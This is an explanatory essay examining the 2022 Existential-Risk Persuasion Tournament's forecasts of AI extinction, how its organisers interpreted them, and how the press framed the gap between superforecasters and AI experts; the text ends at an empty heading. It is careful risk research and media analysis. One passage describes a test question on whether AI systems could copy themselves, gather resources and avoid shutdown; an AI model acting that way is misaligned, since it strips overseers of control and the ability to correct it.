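# How commentators read the 2022 Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament's forecasts of AI extinction

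## What did the tournament ask about AI, and what did each group answer?

The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting contest about threats to humanity's survival. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which the psychologist Philip Tetlock runs with Josh Rosenberg and the economist Ezra Karger, held it from June to October 2022. The participants were specialists in fields such as artificial intelligence, nuclear weapons and biology, and superforecasters, who had earned that name with accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within about two years. At the end, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. FRI published the results in July 2023, and commentators have since disagreed about which number, if either, readers should adopt.

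The project began in 2021. Karger recounted its origin in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, which included a table of his own estimates of the main risks to humanity (10% for AI over the coming century), and people cited the table widely although it held one man's opinions. Other estimates came from papers, op-eds and a quick survey at a conference, and their definitions of an AI disaster ranged from mild harm to human extinction. Karger and Tetlock wanted many people to answer the same carefully worded questions, and they hoped for agreement. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, described the plan as combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction so that the two groups would converge on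 good answers. The groups did not converge in most risk categories.

### Who took part

The tournament had 169 forecasters, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 of them experts. Some accounts swap the two counts, including the post on the AI results that Rose Hadshar wrote with FRI. FRI's full report confirms the count of 80 experts by breaking it down by field: 32 in AI, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk, 9 in climate, and 15 "general" experts who studied long-run risks to humanity as a whole. Hadshar's own table also lists 88 superforecasters who answered the AI questions, which would be impossible if there were only 80.

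FRI recruited its experts by writing to organisations that work on existential risk, university departments, and academic and company laboratories, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. One public call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, invited readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to express interest by filling in a form about their views on existential risk. Hundreds of people applied. Two analysts independently sorted the applicants by publication record and work history, a third rater settled their disagreements, and FRI offered places to those with the most expertise. The group ranged from well-published AI researchers at leading laboratories to graduate students in synthetic biology and generalists at think tanks.

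This is a convenience sample, meaning people the organisers could reach who were willing to give up the time. FRI cautioned that those who signed up did not represent the experts in their fields. So "the median AI expert" means the middle answer among about thirty volunteers, not the view of the AI research profession.

The experts had closer ties to effective altruism and existential-risk work than the superforecasters did, a difference that comes up often in later arguments. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and extinction from AI is a prominent worry within it. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours on work directly related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. The expert percentages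 cover all 80 experts, and those for the 32 AI experts alone may have been different.

Many experts also left early. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) cited the paper's dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. The published medians seem to include people who left. If 19% of the 89 superforecasters dropped out, about 72 remained, yet the AI figures include forecasts from 88. Some of the "final" forecasts are therefore probably the last ones entered by people who left after seeing only part of the debate.

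### The questions and the four stages

FRI asked every participant about two outcomes from AI, catastrophe and extinction, each by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Catastrophe meant AI caused the death of more than 10% of humanity (about 800 million people at today's population) within five years. Extinction meant AI either wiped humanity out or cut the world's population below 5,000. Karger said the team spent about six months on the definitions for the tournament's questions.

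Both of the XPT's definitions are based on the number of deaths. If AI systems permanently took control of the world but left eight billion people alive, that would be neither a catastrophe nor an extinction under them, although many writers on AI risk would call it an existential catastrophe. Ord's 10% estimate covers any destruction of humanity's long-term potential and runs to 2120, so it is not directly comparable to the XPT's 3% or 0.38%.

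The forecasters worked through four stages:

1. Each person forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts from all the fields, and they revised their forecasts after discussion.
3. FRI merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts argued with one another and revised again.
4. Each team looked at the forecasts of other teams and updated a last time.

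Participants debated in writing, posting a rationale with each forecast and commenting on other people's. By Karger's count, they wrote more than five million words. Each team also summarised its main arguments for and against a high forecast.

Contests normally pay people for being right, but nobody can collect on a forecast for 2100. For questions that resolve after 2030, FRI therefore used "reciprocal scoring". Each participant gave a personal forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and the other experts would say, and FRI rewarded those whose predictions came closest. FRI calls this skill "intersubjective accuracy". It also gave prizes for good rationales and bonuses to people who were both persuasive and accurate about the views of others. The method gives forecasters a reason to think hard about how others see the question, but it is unknown whether people who do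 well at it are also good at forecasting the year 2100.

### The medians

Hadshar published medians for all three dates. The last two columns of the table are simple arithmetic on her figures.

| AI outcome | By | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 | 0.34 |
| Catastrophe | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 | 4.3 |
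| Catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 | 9.9 |
| Extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 | 0.02 |
| Extinction | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 | 1.1 |
| Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 | 2.6 |

The superforecaster medians come from 88 people and the expert medians from 29 or 30. For later dates, the gap between the two groups' medians is smaller as a ratio but larger in percentage points.

For 2100, the superforecasters' extinction figure is about 18% of their catastrophe figure, and the experts' is 25% of theirs. These ratios are rough because medians of separate questions do not combine exactly, but they suggest that the groups held fairly similar views on how likely a catastrophe would be to lead to extinction, and differed much more on whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all. That is a little surprising given what the teams wrote. Two of the arguments for a low forecast were that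 the logistics of killing everyone would be extremely hard and that an AI would have little reason to spend effort hunting down people in remote places. Both concern the step from catastrophe to extinction, where the medians differ least. Arguments about whether AI systems would share human values, whether people would hand them control of critical systems and whether regulation would work concern whether a catastrophe would happen in the first place.

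The groups were also closer on what AI would be able to do. The AI experts gave a median date of 2046 for an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of capabilities, and the superforecasters gave 2060. For the year by which an AI would have written three New York Times bestsellers, the answers were 2038 and 2050. They disagreed widely again about economic effects. The AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Karger thought this last disagreement might help explain the one about risk, because a person can expect very capable machines and still expect society to absorb them slowly and under regulation.

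### How big is the gap?

The median expert put the chance of AI extinction at 3% and the median superforecaster at 0.38%, a difference of 2.6 percentage points, or a factor of about 8. The difference in points matters for deciding how much to spend on prevention, because expected deaths scale with it, and 2.6% of today's population is about 210 million people. The ratio shows how much evidence would move a superforecaster to the experts' position. By Bayes' rule, a person at 0.38% would move to 3% after seeing evidence about eight times as likely if AI is going to cause extinction as if it is not. That is a moderate amount of evidence, but participants did not produce it in four months of paid argument.

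The Forecasting Research Institute reported that few participants, even among the most active, changed their minds during the tournament, although participants could win money for persuading others.

Comparisons between risks also depend on whether they use ratios or differences in percentage points. FRI's announcement described the groups as furthest apart on AI "in percentage point terms" and most similar on nuclear war. But the nuclear experts put extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100 at about 0.5%, roughly seven times the superforecasters' 0.07%, and that ratio is close to the one for AI. Both groups put extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%. Karger inferred that the experts were not simply more alarmed about everything, since the groups agreed on the one risk with a base rate from a long historical record.

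### The figures that people confuse with these

FRI also asked about extinction from any cause by 2100. The median superforecaster answered 1% and the median expert 6%. For catastrophe from any cause, the answers were 9% and 20%. These numbers appear at the top of FRI's announcement, and readers often mistake the extinction figures for the AI forecast. Those figures cover all causes, including nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI, and the 6% comes from experts in all the fields, fewer than half of whom were AI experts.

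Even Karger has mixed up these figures. In his conversation with Rodriguez, he correctly gave the AI extinction medians as 3% and 0.38%, but then recalled them as "6% for AI experts and 1% for superforecasters" while introducing a later study. The mistake is easy to make because the same pair of numbers appears in a third place.

That third place is a survey FRI sent to participants after the tournament. It asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070, defining AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or that transform the world as profoundly as such systems would. On that assumption, the median forecast of extinction by 2100 was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among AI experts. Only 78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts replied, and they had been less worried than the whole group, with unconditional medians for AI extinction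 of 0.225% and 2%. Measured against those medians, assuming AGI by 2070 raised the superforecasters' forecast a little more than fourfold and the experts' threefold. For extinction by 2200, the medians on the same assumption were 3% and 7%.

According to Hadshar, the survey's conditional question asked for the probability "of human extinction" given AGI by 2070 and did not say that AI had to be the cause. Hadshar labels the answers as AI extinction risk, and most respondents probably understood the question that way because it came after months of argument about AI. If respondents took it literally, they would have included nuclear war and pandemics, and the conditional figure for AI alone would be lower than 1%.

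The superforecasters' answers also seem inconsistent. Their median date for advanced AI was 2060, which suggests that at least half of them thought it more likely than not by 2070. Multiplying a better-than-even chance of AGI by a 1% risk if it comes gives at least 0.5%, about twice the 0.225% that superforecasters gave without being told to assume AGI. The forecasters may still have been consistent, since full substitution for human labour is a higher bar than a list of capabilities, and medians of different questions need not fit together. People may also give a higher number for a disaster once someone has asked them to picture the first step towards it. Either way, doubt about whether AGI will arrive explains only part of the low figure, because even when told to assume it would, the median superforecaster put the chance that humanity survives the century at 99%.

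## How did the Forecasting Research Institute read its own result?

FRI published both medians and left readers to choose between them. Before the XPT began, FRI researchers had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) that ordinary tournaments suit extinction risks badly, because forecasters wait a long time to learn whether they were right and because it is hard to find near-term events that could stand in for the distant outcome. When FRI announced the results in July 2023, it presented the XPT partly as an experiment on that problem. Over the coming decades, it would check whether people who did well on questions for 2024 also did well on those for 2030 and 2050. It would also test whether skill at predicting other participants' forecasts is an early sign of a reliable forecaster.

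In her post on the AI results, Hadshar wrote that it "is unclear" what the forecasts tell us about AI risk. She thought the superforecasters might be less prone to groupthink than specialists, but she found little evidence that their accuracy carries over to technical subjects like AI, to distant dates, or to events unlike any in their track record. She wrote that readers' conclusions should depend on when they expect advanced AI and which group they expect to be more accurate.

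FRI's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* resolves the apparent inconsistency between the superforecasters' unconditional extinction forecast of 0.225% and their 1% forecast conditional on AGI by 2070. The median superforecaster gave AGI, under the survey's demanding definition, only a 13% chance of arriving by then. Multiplying that chance by the 1% risk gives 0.13%, which leaves about 0.1 percentage points of the unconditional forecast for AGI that arrives later and for AI that falls short of AGI.

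### The people who predicted others best gave lower numbers

One finding did seem to favour the low figure. Participants with high intersubjective accuracy, meaning those who best predicted what other forecasters would say, gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The pattern held among the experts as well as among the superforecasters. Hadshar compared the top fifth of each group with the whole group:

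| AI outcome by 2100 | All superforecasters (88) | Their top fifth (16) | All AI experts (29 or 30) | Their top fifth (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| Extinction | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

The AI experts who best predicted other people's answers gave extinction a probability less than a tenth of the figure for AI experts as a whole, and lower than the median superforecaster's.

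Hadshar said this is a reason to give the lower numbers more weight if people who are good at predicting opinions are also good at predicting events. She cited evidence that they are on short-range questions. Karger described a related experiment in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris. He and his co-authors divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups and gave them short-run questions. They offered the first group no reward for accuracy, paid the second by how close its answers came to the truth, and paid the third by how close its answers came to those of a set of superforecasters. The second and third groups did about equally well, and both did better than the first.

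Commenters soon cited the finding in arguments about whose forecasts to believe. A reader of FRI's summary post asked what to make of Samotsvety, a forecasting group whose 13 participating members had put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%. Another commenter replied that one reason to prefer the XPT's superforecasters was that the best intersubjective forecasters gave low estimates. In Samotsvety's favor, the commenter guessed that its members had thought about AI for longer and knew more about the technology.

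Hadshar herself gave one important reason to be careful with this finding. The superforecasters scored higher than the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another, so their advantage may come from knowing their colleagues.

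The scoring can also reward someone for holding a common opinion. Suppose one participant puts AI extinction at 0.3% and another puts it at 10%, and both assume that everybody else agrees with them. The first predicts the superforecasters' forecast almost exactly and misses the AI experts' by 2.7 percentage points. The second misses them by 9.6 and 7 points. The first will score better, although neither has shown knowledge of AI or insight into other people. Participants would also score well if they made a mistake about AI that most of the others made too.

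Karger's experiment supports paying people to predict the answers of a well-chosen group when nobody can check the truth. It does not remove this worry, because it does not show that, among people who all have that incentive, those who best predict opinion also best predict events in 2100. The evidence for the expert half of the pattern is also weak, since the median of five people's answers is a single person's answer.

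### A change of emphasis in the journal version

The 2023 announcement reported that few participants had changed their minds and left the reasons for later work. In the journal article *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argued that this stalemate would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as Bayes' rule requires. They wrote that it is less puzzling if people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely when their forecasts were unlikely to embarrass them soon. In support, they reported that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. These participants also overestimated other people's long-run forecasts.

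This reading is less neutral than the 2023 one, because the abstract's evidence of biased reasoning concerns only the worried side. The first piece of evidence also has another possible explanation. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous only after it surpasses human ability would, without any bias, give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Karger made a similar point in 2024, when he said that a flat line and an exponential curve are very hard to tell apart near the start. The second piece of evidence overlaps with the intersubjective finding. If the most worried participants overestimated everyone else's worry, they got low intersubjective scores, and that alone would make the high scorers look calmer. The two results are therefore not separate reasons to favour 0.38%. Karger and colleagues did not endorse that figure, and they acknowledged that even skilled forecasters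 are limited in how well they can predict rare or unprecedented events.

The stalemate was also less complete than the summaries suggest. Karger told Rodriguez that the first-stage medians for AI extinction by 2100 were 0.5% for superforecasters and 6% for AI experts. By the end of the tournament, the gap had narrowed from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, and the ratio from 12 to 8. Karger put little weight on this change because it was statistically significant by a standard test only if the forecasts were treated as independent of each other, and because the experts may have been responding to news about AI safety. He also called the dropout rate a big problem for measuring changes of mind, though he thought it mattered much less for the final medians.

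### A second, longer argument

Some participants complained that the debate in the XPT had been shallow. Karger, who had read the exchanges as they happened, thought some were excellent and compared others to two ten-year-olds arguing about something they did not understand. He added that critics can make this complaint about any study of expert opinion. FRI had by then tried a more intensive debate on AI alone, in a follow-up held in April and May 2023. It published the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

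The study was an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. FRI brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had given very low forecasts in the XPT. Critics had said the XPT's experts represented the worried side poorly, so FRI recruited the concerned group through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and from people in the wider effective altruism community. For eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the work and the median concerned participant spent 31.

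The sceptics and the concerned group forecast the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Much of that fall may have had nothing to do with the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's language model.

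FRI called this moderate evidence against the idea that the two sides disagree because they have not engaged properly, noting that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Karger was more definite, and saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement. The study is a reasonable but limited answer to the charge of shallowness. FRI chose people because their forecasts were 250 times apart, and the sceptics had already been through the XPT without changing their minds. Such people may be the hardest to persuade, and an undecided AI researcher might respond quite differently to the same 80 hours.

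The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. FRI calculated that, for the median pair of participants, the answer would narrow the disagreement by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

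The forecasts behind this question show why the number is so small. The sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance. If it happened, they would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, still far below the concerned group's. If it didn't happen by 2030, the concerned group would lower its estimate, but it would remain far above the sceptics'. FRI pointed out that a result like this is to be expected, because people who knew of a single question that could settle a large disagreement would already disagree less. Karger cautioned that nobody asked the participants how they would react if many cruxes came out the same way, partly because thirty yes-or-no questions have about a billion combinations of answers. Karger also cautioned that people may be poor at predicting how they will change their minds.

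### Closer over a thousand years

The two sides were much closer on the distant future. FRI asked how likely AI was to cause any of a set of bad outcomes within 1,000 years, which included extinction, a halving of the human population, and a drop in average wellbeing below 4 out of 10. The median probability was 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the concerned. Both groups also expected AI to outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% and 88%. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

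Karger concluded from this that both groups see AI as dangerous and disagree mostly about when the danger will come. That may be right, but the long-run question allowed more time than the question about 2100 and also counted milder disasters. If a sceptic spread 30% evenly over a thousand years, about 2% would fall before 2100, nearly twenty times the sceptics' 0.12% for existential catastrophe. So the typical sceptic must either expect most of the danger in later centuries or be thinking largely of outcomes that humanity would survive. Only the first explanation is a disagreement about timing, and we can't determine from the medians how much each contributes.

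FRI also thought the disagreement went beyond AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, while the concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of humans drove many less intelligent species to extinction. There had been signs of such a difference in the XPT, where participants who gave high forecasts for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear war and biological risks. Karger suggested that these people see the world as more fragile in general, but conceded that the data could not distinguish this from simple optimism and pessimism.

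### Karger's answer to "whom should we trust?"

In September 2024 Rodriguez asked Karger whether the superforecasters or the experts deserved more weight. Karger said he held fairly strong views about these risks and that the report had not changed them much. He said the superforecasters' track record counted in their favor, but that it came from relatively normal times. If AI is changing so fast that only people at the frontier can follow it, he said, the experts may be the better guide.

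Karger also explained how recruitment could have distorted both medians. The experts most alarmed about AI may have been too busy trying to reduce the danger to spend about 50 hours on a forecasting project, which would make the expert median too low. Karger was not very worried about this, because the XPT's expert figures resembled those in earlier research. Three superforecasters told him they were declining to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks and they would not enjoy the questions. If others stayed away for the same reason, the superforecaster median is too high. Both effects would make the measured gap smaller than the real one. The experts' ties to effective altruism, which Karger acknowledged, may instead have widened the measured gap by pushing the expert median up.

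Karger warned against the common assumption that the truth lies somewhere between the two groups' numbers, because both groups could be wrong in the same direction. Researchers know little about how well people forecast very unlikely events. Such events usually don't happen, so the outcome rarely shows whether 1% or one in a million was the better forecast.

FRI's survey of the public shows how much this could matter. Several hundred people recruited online gave a median forecast of 2% for AI extinction by 2100. When FRI then showed the same people a list of known low probabilities, their median fell to one in 30 million. Some of the drop was probably anchoring, in which people's answers are pulled toward numbers they have just seen. When FRI removed the smallest probabilities from the list, several people chose the lowest one left. An FRI employee, commenting on the 2023 announcement in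 a personal capacity, thought experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible. FRI had not tested either group by the time of the interview.

Rodriguez asked whether questions with near-term answers would help decide between the groups. Karger expected muddled results. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reported that the two groups had performed about equally well overall.

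### A decision that survives both figures

Rodriguez objected that people sometimes have to pick a number. She mentioned the researcher Matt Clancy, whose study of whether scientific progress does more good than harm reached very different results depending on which group's forecasts he used. Karger replied that people should work out the decision with each group's figure. He said that if the answer is the same, the disagreement does not matter for that decision, and if the answer changes, they should be less confident in it.

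An invented policy shows how the rule works. Suppose a programme of AI safety inspections costs $100 billion and would reduce the risk of AI extinction by a tenth, whatever that risk is. Count only the eight billion people alive today. If the risk is 0.38%, the programme removes 0.038 percentage points and saves about 3 million lives in expectation, at roughly $33,000 each. If the risk is 3%, it removes 0.3 points and saves 24 million lives, at about $4,200 each. Whether to fund it depends on how much the government is willing to pay to save a life:

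| Most the government will pay per life | Risk at which the programme breaks even | Decision at 0.38% | Decision at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.0125% | Fund | Fund |
| $10,000 | 1.25% | Reject | Fund |
| $1,000 | 12.5% | Reject | Reject |

At $1 million or $1,000 per life, the government can decide without knowing which group is right, but at $10,000 it cannot. Karger's advice to be less confident does not settle whether to spend the money. If the government takes a weighted average of the two figures, the programme is worth funding once the experts' figure gets about a third of the weight, but to set the weights it still has to decide how much to trust each group.

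The rule also doesn't account for Karger's own warning that the true risk may lie outside the two figures. A programme that passes at both 0.38% and 3% would still fail, even at $1 million per life, if the real risk were one in 30 million. Checking the two medians is a sensible minimum, but the break-even risk is more useful because a reader can compare it with any estimate.

### Where the groups agreed

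The two groups gave similar answers when FRI asked them how to divide resources among the risks. In surveys before and after the tournament, participants divided an extra $10,000 and then the time of 100 new researchers, and both groups gave AI the largest share each time. A third question asked them to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything to prevent catastrophes. AI came first there too, except in the superforecasters' second survey, where it came second to nuclear war.

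Hadshar suggested that the superforecasters saw AI as underfunded at the margin, even though they thought nuclear war should get more money overall. That would fit their forecasts, which put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 4% for nuclear war and 2.13% for AI. But the answers only rank AI against other catastrophic risks, so they do not show that either group would take money from hospitals or schools to pay for AI safety.

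Many sceptics in the 2023 follow-up also thought that even their own low forecasts were high enough to worry about. One wrote that governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying just as they would to a 25% chance. Karger wondered whether the groups would also agree on particular policies, such as making AI developers legally liable for harm, even though their forecasts differ about tenfold. The XPT had concentrated on the probabilities, and he suggested that later research could check this possibility.

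## How did the press report the gap, and did it take a side?

Journalists who covered the gap could take a side by telling readers which group to believe, or by choosing labels, background facts and an order for the numbers that made one forecast look more sensible. A blogger took the first approach in Wash Park Prophet's *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (2023), trusting the superforecasters because of their better track record. TIME and Vox did not tell readers which group to believe, and neither did the headline, subheading and opening of The Economist's article. All three framed the groups in ways that could sway a reader, though not all in the same direction.

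### The Economist's "more optimistic" superforecasters

The Economist covered the tournament on 10 July 2023 in *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* Its subheading was "Professional 'superforecasters' are more optimistic about the future than AI experts". The comparison is accurate whichever group turns out to be right, so it isn't advice on whom to believe. But "optimistic" usually describes a temperament, so a reader could attribute the superforecasters' lower estimates to a hopeful outlook. "Professional" instead lends them authority by suggesting that they forecast such risks for a living, when their record is mostly in short-range geopolitics.

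The article opened with the physicist Enrico Fermi offering his colleagues a bet in 1945 on whether the first nuclear test would set fire to the atmosphere. The Economist added that another physicist, Hans Bethe, had already calculated that this was almost certainly impossible. It then turned to the open letter of May 2023 in which leading figures in AI called for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. The Fermi story gives readers little reason to dismiss experts' fears about AI, because Bethe could work out the answer from known physics. Nobody has a similar calculation for AI, which is why FRI had to ask people for their opinions.

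Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* quoted the passage in which The Economist reported the numbers. The Economist gave the superforecasters' medians first, 2.1% for a catastrophe caused by AI and 0.38% for extinction, and then the AI experts' 12% and 3%. It correctly used the figures for AI rather than the 1% and 6% for extinction from any cause.

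The Economist also compared the death of a tenth of humanity with the second world war, which killed about 3% of the world's population. So the "optimistic" group, who were optimistic only in comparison with the experts, thought there was roughly a one in 50 chance that AI would cause something more than three times as deadly as that war, relative to population.

Digital Watch also summarised the reasons for the gap. Superforecasters accepted that AI could make other dangers worse but were less sure about the dangers specific to AI, and the two groups disagreed about how society would respond and about the limits of human intelligence in dealing with risks. Digital Watch covered only these differences in belief. It did not mention that the experts were volunteers with much closer ties to effective altruism, or that nobody had tested the superforecasters on questions about the distant future.

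### How the story changed in retelling

The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski retold The Economist's story in a book on ChatGPT, and the technology site Built In published the passage as *Could AI Achieve Superintelligence?* (2024). He wrote that The Economist had put the question to 15 AI experts and 89 superforecasters. The number of superforecasters is correct, but FRI ran the study, and 32 of the experts specialised in AI. Fifteen is the number of "general" experts on long-run risks, so someone may have copied the wrong line of the breakdown.

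Sejnowski also wrote that the AI experts' pessimism did not change after they learned the superforecasters' answers. In fact, the experts' median forecast for extinction halved over the tournament, although Karger doubted that the debate caused this.

The Economist's subheading had compared the superforecasters with the experts, as if the superforecasters' calm needed explaining. Sejnowski instead treated the experts' worry as the puzzle, writing that it was still unclear why they were more pessimistic. Both descriptions fit the same numbers, but either one could lead readers to treat one group as normal and look for what went wrong with the other. Sejnowski thought that people guessing without data fall back on their prior beliefs. He recommended moving forward optimistically while planning for the worst, but he did not tell readers to adopt the superforecasters' figure.

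Luckbox magazine's *Is AI Exciting New Tech or an Existential Threat?* gave the experts' forecast first. It reported that specialists gave AI a 3% chance of wiping out humanity and that "forecasting generalists" put it at less than 1%. Both figures are correct, but "less than 1%" hides the size of the disagreement. Readers can tell only that the experts' figure is more than three times the other, when it is about eight times. Luckbox called the chance of extinction slim and the experts' 12% chance of catastrophe "frightening". It also called the superforecasters "trained forecasters", but the reason to listen to them is that they earned their name by forecasting accurately, whatever their training.

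### TIME's case against expert forecasters

TIME covered the XPT's forecasts of when AGI would arrive but left out its extinction figures. In *When Might AI Outsmart Us?*, Henshall (2024) opened with the computer scientist Herbert Simon's failed 1960 prediction that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. He then reported that AI company leaders expected AGI within a few years, surveyed AI researchers expected it later, and superforecasters expected it later still.

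He introduced the superforecasters with a general argument against experts. Between 1984 and 2003, Tetlock collected 82,361 forecasts from 284 experts on questions such as whether Mikhail Gorbachev would lose power in a coup. The experts often did no better than chance, and the more famous ones tended to do worse. Tetlock's team beat all its rivals in a forecasting contest that a US intelligence research agency launched in 2010. The team's forecasts were reportedly 30% more accurate than those of intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

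Henshall went straight on to the main weakness of this argument for siding with the superforecasters. He reported Karger's view that superforecasters have proved reasonably accurate up to about two years ahead, and that it is unclear whether the skill extends to questions like the arrival of AGI. He did not mention a second weakness. Tetlock's early study showed that experts on politics forecast politics badly, but it did not test whether AI researchers are worse than generalists at forecasting AI.

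For the superforecasters' view of AGI, Henshall used a question that 31 of them had answered, about when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The median forecaster gave a 1% chance by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. Henshall summed this up as AGI being as likely as not by 2070. He compared it with two other estimates:

- 2047, from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI
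- 2033, from a model by the research group Epoch, which estimated when AI would be powerful enough to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did

This makes the superforecasters look 23 years more cautious than the researchers. Much of that difference may come from when people answered. The superforecasters answered in 2022, while AI Impacts ran its survey in autumn 2023, after a year of rapid progress that included GPT-4. Henshall gave these dates and reported that when AI Impacts asked researchers the same question in 2022, their answer was 2060, only 10 years earlier than the superforecasters'. But he compared the superforecasters' 2022 answer with the researchers' 2023 answer.

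The definition of AGI matters at least as much. The XPT's superforecasters gave a median date of 2060 for an AI system that met a list of capabilities, ten years earlier than the date in TIME. FRI's later survey used a more demanding definition, and the median superforecaster gave AGI only a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. So the same group can look fairly bullish or very sceptical about AGI, depending on which question a journalist picks.

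The only forecast of disaster in TIME's article came from the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. Their median estimate was a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction. The article did not mention that the superforecasters had given extinction a much lower probability.

At the end of the article, Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts survey, argued that governments and companies should act now because a tenth of the surveyed researchers thought AI might be able to do any human task by 2030. She suggested safety research, mandatory testing and international coordination. The computer scientist Stuart Russell also called for early action. Henshall thus gave the best argument for trusting superforecasters, then closed with a case for action based on the researchers' forecasts. That argument and the case for action are compatible, since a government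 can prepare for something it thinks unlikely, but readers could have found support for either side in the article.

### Vox's two camps

Vox ran the fullest account of FRI's follow-up study of sceptics and worried participants, Dylan Matthews's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (March 2024). The headline favoured neither group. Matthews told readers at the start that he was unsure how dangerous AI was. He was still largely undecided at the end, though he thought he had learned from the study why the question was hard.

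Matthews explained the disagreement much as FRI did. The less worried participants expected human-level AI to take longer, partly because they thought it would need new breakthroughs, and many also thought it would need robots that could do physical work. The two sides also disagreed about which of them had to prove its case. Matthews guessed that most people outside AI would find the claim that machines will kill everyone more extraordinary than the claim that they won't. He set out the opposing argument with some sympathy, comparing superhuman AI to the arrival of a more capable species and citing what happened to the Neanderthals. He quoted an anonymous participant from each side without declaring either right.

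The article's weakness is its description of who was arguing. Matthews opened with a dispute between two groups who both understand machine learning deeply, and presented the study as an attempt to find out which is right. But most of the sceptics in the study were superforecasters, whom FRI had brought in as generalists. The study could show why generalists with very low forecasts disagreed with worried specialists, but it provided little evidence about why AI researchers disagree with one another.

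Matthews also conflated the two studies. He described how FRI had earlier questioned experts and superforecasters, then wrote that FRI had "the two groups" spend many hours in discussion. FRI had recruited the worried group separately, but a reader would assume that the same people took part in both studies. FRI's own summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, made the studies easy to conflate because it described the worried participants as domain experts and the sceptics as mainly superforecasters.

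Matthews gave the follow-up's numbers and none of the XPT's. His readers saw "experts" at 25% and superforecasters at 0.1%, but were not told that the median AI expert in the XPT had put extinction at 3%. The follow-up's question was also broader, and FRI had chosen participants who disagreed strongly, so the gap between them was not an estimate of the gap between AI experts and superforecasters in general.

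The accounts therefore left readers with very different ideas of how far apart the groups were:

| Account | Less worried group | More worried group | Ratio | What the figures measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist | 0.38% | 3% | 8 | AI extinction by 2100, XPT medians |
| Luckbox | "less than 1%" | 3% | more than 3 | The same medians, one of them rounded |
| Henshall | none | 5% | none | "Extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction, AI Impacts survey |
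| Matthews | 0.1%, later 0.12% | 25%, later 20% | 250, later about 170 | Extinction or lasting collapse by 2100, follow-up study |

Matthews called the two sides "optimists" and "pessimists" but left out their thousand-year forecasts, which make those labels misleading. The "optimists" saw a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI over that period, which few readers would call optimistic.

### The missing warning about small numbers

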